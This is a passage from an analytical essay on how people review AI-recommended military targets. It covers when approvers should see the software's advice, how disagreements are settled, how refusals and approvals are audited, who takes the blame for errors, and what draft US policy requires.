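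The first judgement therefore has to affect how the case is handled. If an approver first rejects a target and then accepts it after seeing the recommendation, the system could require her to explain the change or send the case to someone else, though this safeguard is also untested.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see an AI's recommendation need not slow them down. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs with the help of an AI. Those who recorded their own findings first took about as long as those who saw the AI's findings immediately. They agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they were more independent but no better at spotting its mistakes. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, which is a drawback if the procedure relies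 on reviewers to refer doubtful cases.

Seeing the AI's answer first made little difference for life-threatening findings. Perhaps experts think for themselves when the stakes are high. Those findings may also have been easier to see.

### What should happen when the person and the machine disagree?

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a procedure in which the first person never sees the AI's answer. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. In simulations using more than 41,000 human decisions from earlier studies of medical diagnosis, misinformation and other subjects, the procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice.

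When the AI was wrong, however, the procedure did about 12 points worse. People who had already reached a correct answer kept it 80% of the time after receiving wrong advice, but the tie-breaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. A tie-breaker who can overrule a refusal could therefore cause more wrongful strikes, even if decisions become more accurate on average.

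A military could instead refuse every strike on which the approver and the software disagree. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI disagreed with the first person correctly in 21% of cases and incorrectly in 13%. If the proportions were the same in targeting, refusing would be the better rule whenever a wrongful strike did more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a missed valid one.

In *Design for responsibility*, de Greef and Leveringhaus (2015) worry that distance and autonomy weaken operators' moral perception. They propose a broader design, a "partnership architecture" that includes concurrent views of the world and working agreements, so that operators use appropriate information when they decide. For the warehouse, the screen could display the approver's assessment next to the software's, and an agreement made before the operation could forbid a strike until she has consulted a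 second source. This is a design proposal rather than an experimental result, and it would fail if both views came from the same camera.

### Auditing refusals as well as approvals

Approvers who have to explain only one kind of decision, approval or refusal, will tend to make the other. Refusing a recommendation doesn't prove that the approver checked it carefully. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of the advice they rejected was correct. More detailed interfaces led people to follow the AI more often but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

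An auditor could pick decisions at random and examine them before anyone knows how they turned out. This would avoid hindsight bias and catch careless approvals of correct targets.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes a distinction that is useful for such an audit. People can be judged by whether the AI turned out to be right, or by whether it was sensible to rely on it, given how well the AI and the person could each be expected to perform. Under the second standard, an approver would not be blamed for bad luck. But she would be excused for never checking software that usually outperforms her, so auditors would also have to find out whether she had done the checking that was her job.

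Kupfer and colleagues suggest putting deliberate errors into a decision aid and telling people when they miss one, though they did not test this. The planted errors would give auditors cases with a known answer. In a targeting system, this would be safe only in exercises or with launches blocked.

Auditors should be careful about using the results to rank people. If an approver accepts 6 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. A commander who punished her for doing worse than a colleague who accepted four might be punishing her for bad luck. If most of a unit accepts the same planted error, the display or the procedure is a more likely cause than any one person.

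### Who would take the blame?

Better records could worsen a danger that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an accident absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the system and the people who built or bought it.

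An approver's written note of the contrary evidence would help anyone looking for a scapegoat, because it proves she knew about that evidence. If she expects her superiors to use it that way, she has a reason to note only weak evidence or to stop looking for any. The record should also include how long she had, which sources were working and who set the pace. If it shows that she had two minutes and no live video, her commander should be the first to explain the mistake. She also needs to be able to answer "I can't tell from this" without being penalised.

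Filler worries more about commanders who escape blame. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter from the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies (a US defence institute), he argues that commanders may treat a machine's output as "moral insulation" and experience a killing as something the technology authorised rather than as their own decision. In his view, a commander who can't explain when a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it.

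Filler also warns that a good log can show how a decision came about, but a person still has to answer for it. He holds developers responsible for foreseeable flaws, operators for judging the context and commanders for authorising the system's use. He wants organisations to be able to trace each risk and shortcut to the person who accepted it.

Elish's warning and Filler's argument are compatible if people answer for what they could actually control, but not if formal authority is enough to make someone responsible. Filler holds that responsibility follows authority, and an approver with two minutes per target has the authority to refuse, at least on paper. But he also writes that human approval is meaningless when it becomes a mere procedure, which suggests he would first consider the responsibility of whoever created the procedure.

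Filler's naval example shows how strict the principle can be. A captain loses her command if her ship negligently causes a collision, even if she was asleep at the time. This gives captains a strong reason to train their crews well, but it could also punish a captain who had done so. Filler replies that the navy does not punish leaders for every failure, but removes those who fail to build an organisation that can act responsibly without them.

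### Can human review make a bad tool seem acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can legitimise a flawed tool. People often can't catch the tool's mistakes, but their presence reassures the public that someone will. Green wanted institutions to show that their oversight works before they rely on it.

*Putting a human in the loop* supports part of this argument. When participants had to delegate a prediction completely, 66% chose an algorithm over another person. Letting them adjust the recommendation raised that share by seven percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but reduced accuracy.

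A prison system in Catalonia may be a real example. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, software that rates inmates' risk of reoffending. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the inmates it rated as high-risk reoffended. That doesn't prove that officials should have disagreed more, because the rating could still be useful if other inmates reoffended much less often. But RisCanvi does not display the 18% figure, so officials probably didn't know one of the most useful facts about the ratings they were reviewing.

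Green's objection is strongest when nobody measures what the approvers catch. If they accept half of the wrong recommendations planted to test them, their commander should not present them as a reliable safeguard. Even a successful redesign does not fully answer him. In the warehouse example, nine wrong targets still get through, and a commander who trusts the new procedure might adopt software she would otherwise have rejected.

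### Would it be better to certify the weapon?

Cummings's 2019 call for certification, in Technology and Society, is an alternative to relying on whoever approves each strike. She thinks militaries would be obliged to use a weapon that proved better than people at recognising targets. She did not expect such a weapon soon for moving or unexpected targets, but her 2019 doubts about computer vision are a poor guide to current systems.

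She illustrates her argument with two accidents. In 1994, American fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the maps were faulty and the review did not catch the mistake.

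The helicopter accident supports Cummings's case, because a weapon that reliably recognised friendly aircraft would not have attacked. The embassy bombing does not support it, because a perfectly certified bomb would have destroyed the embassy just as accurately. A certified missile would also have hit the school in Minab. Cummings acknowledges that people make mistakes when they select targets, but thinks it is at least clear who is accountable for them.

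For errors like these, certifying weapons cannot replace checking targets. Planners often choose fixed targets days or weeks ahead, so approvers have time to look for independent evidence. Certification would at least require militaries to measure how well people identify targets, since they can't show that a weapon is better than people without that baseline.

### What does US policy require?

US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not clearly define them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The requirement comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons systems. The scope of such rules is also disputed. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons"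 means.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require by law that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Systems would have to let people supervise and stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses so that other units could learn from them before a disaster happens.

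This would give auditors much of the material they need. But none of the duties the Arms Control Association lists sets a minimum review time or requires evidence independent of the software. The draft also gives the Pentagon's operational testing office the job of making sure systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The military is under pressure to move quickly. In June, President Trump directed it to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In December, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The military can adopt software quickly without rushing approval of the targets it recommends, but unless commanders set a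 separate standard for approvals, officers may reasonably assume that their superiors want those to be fast too.
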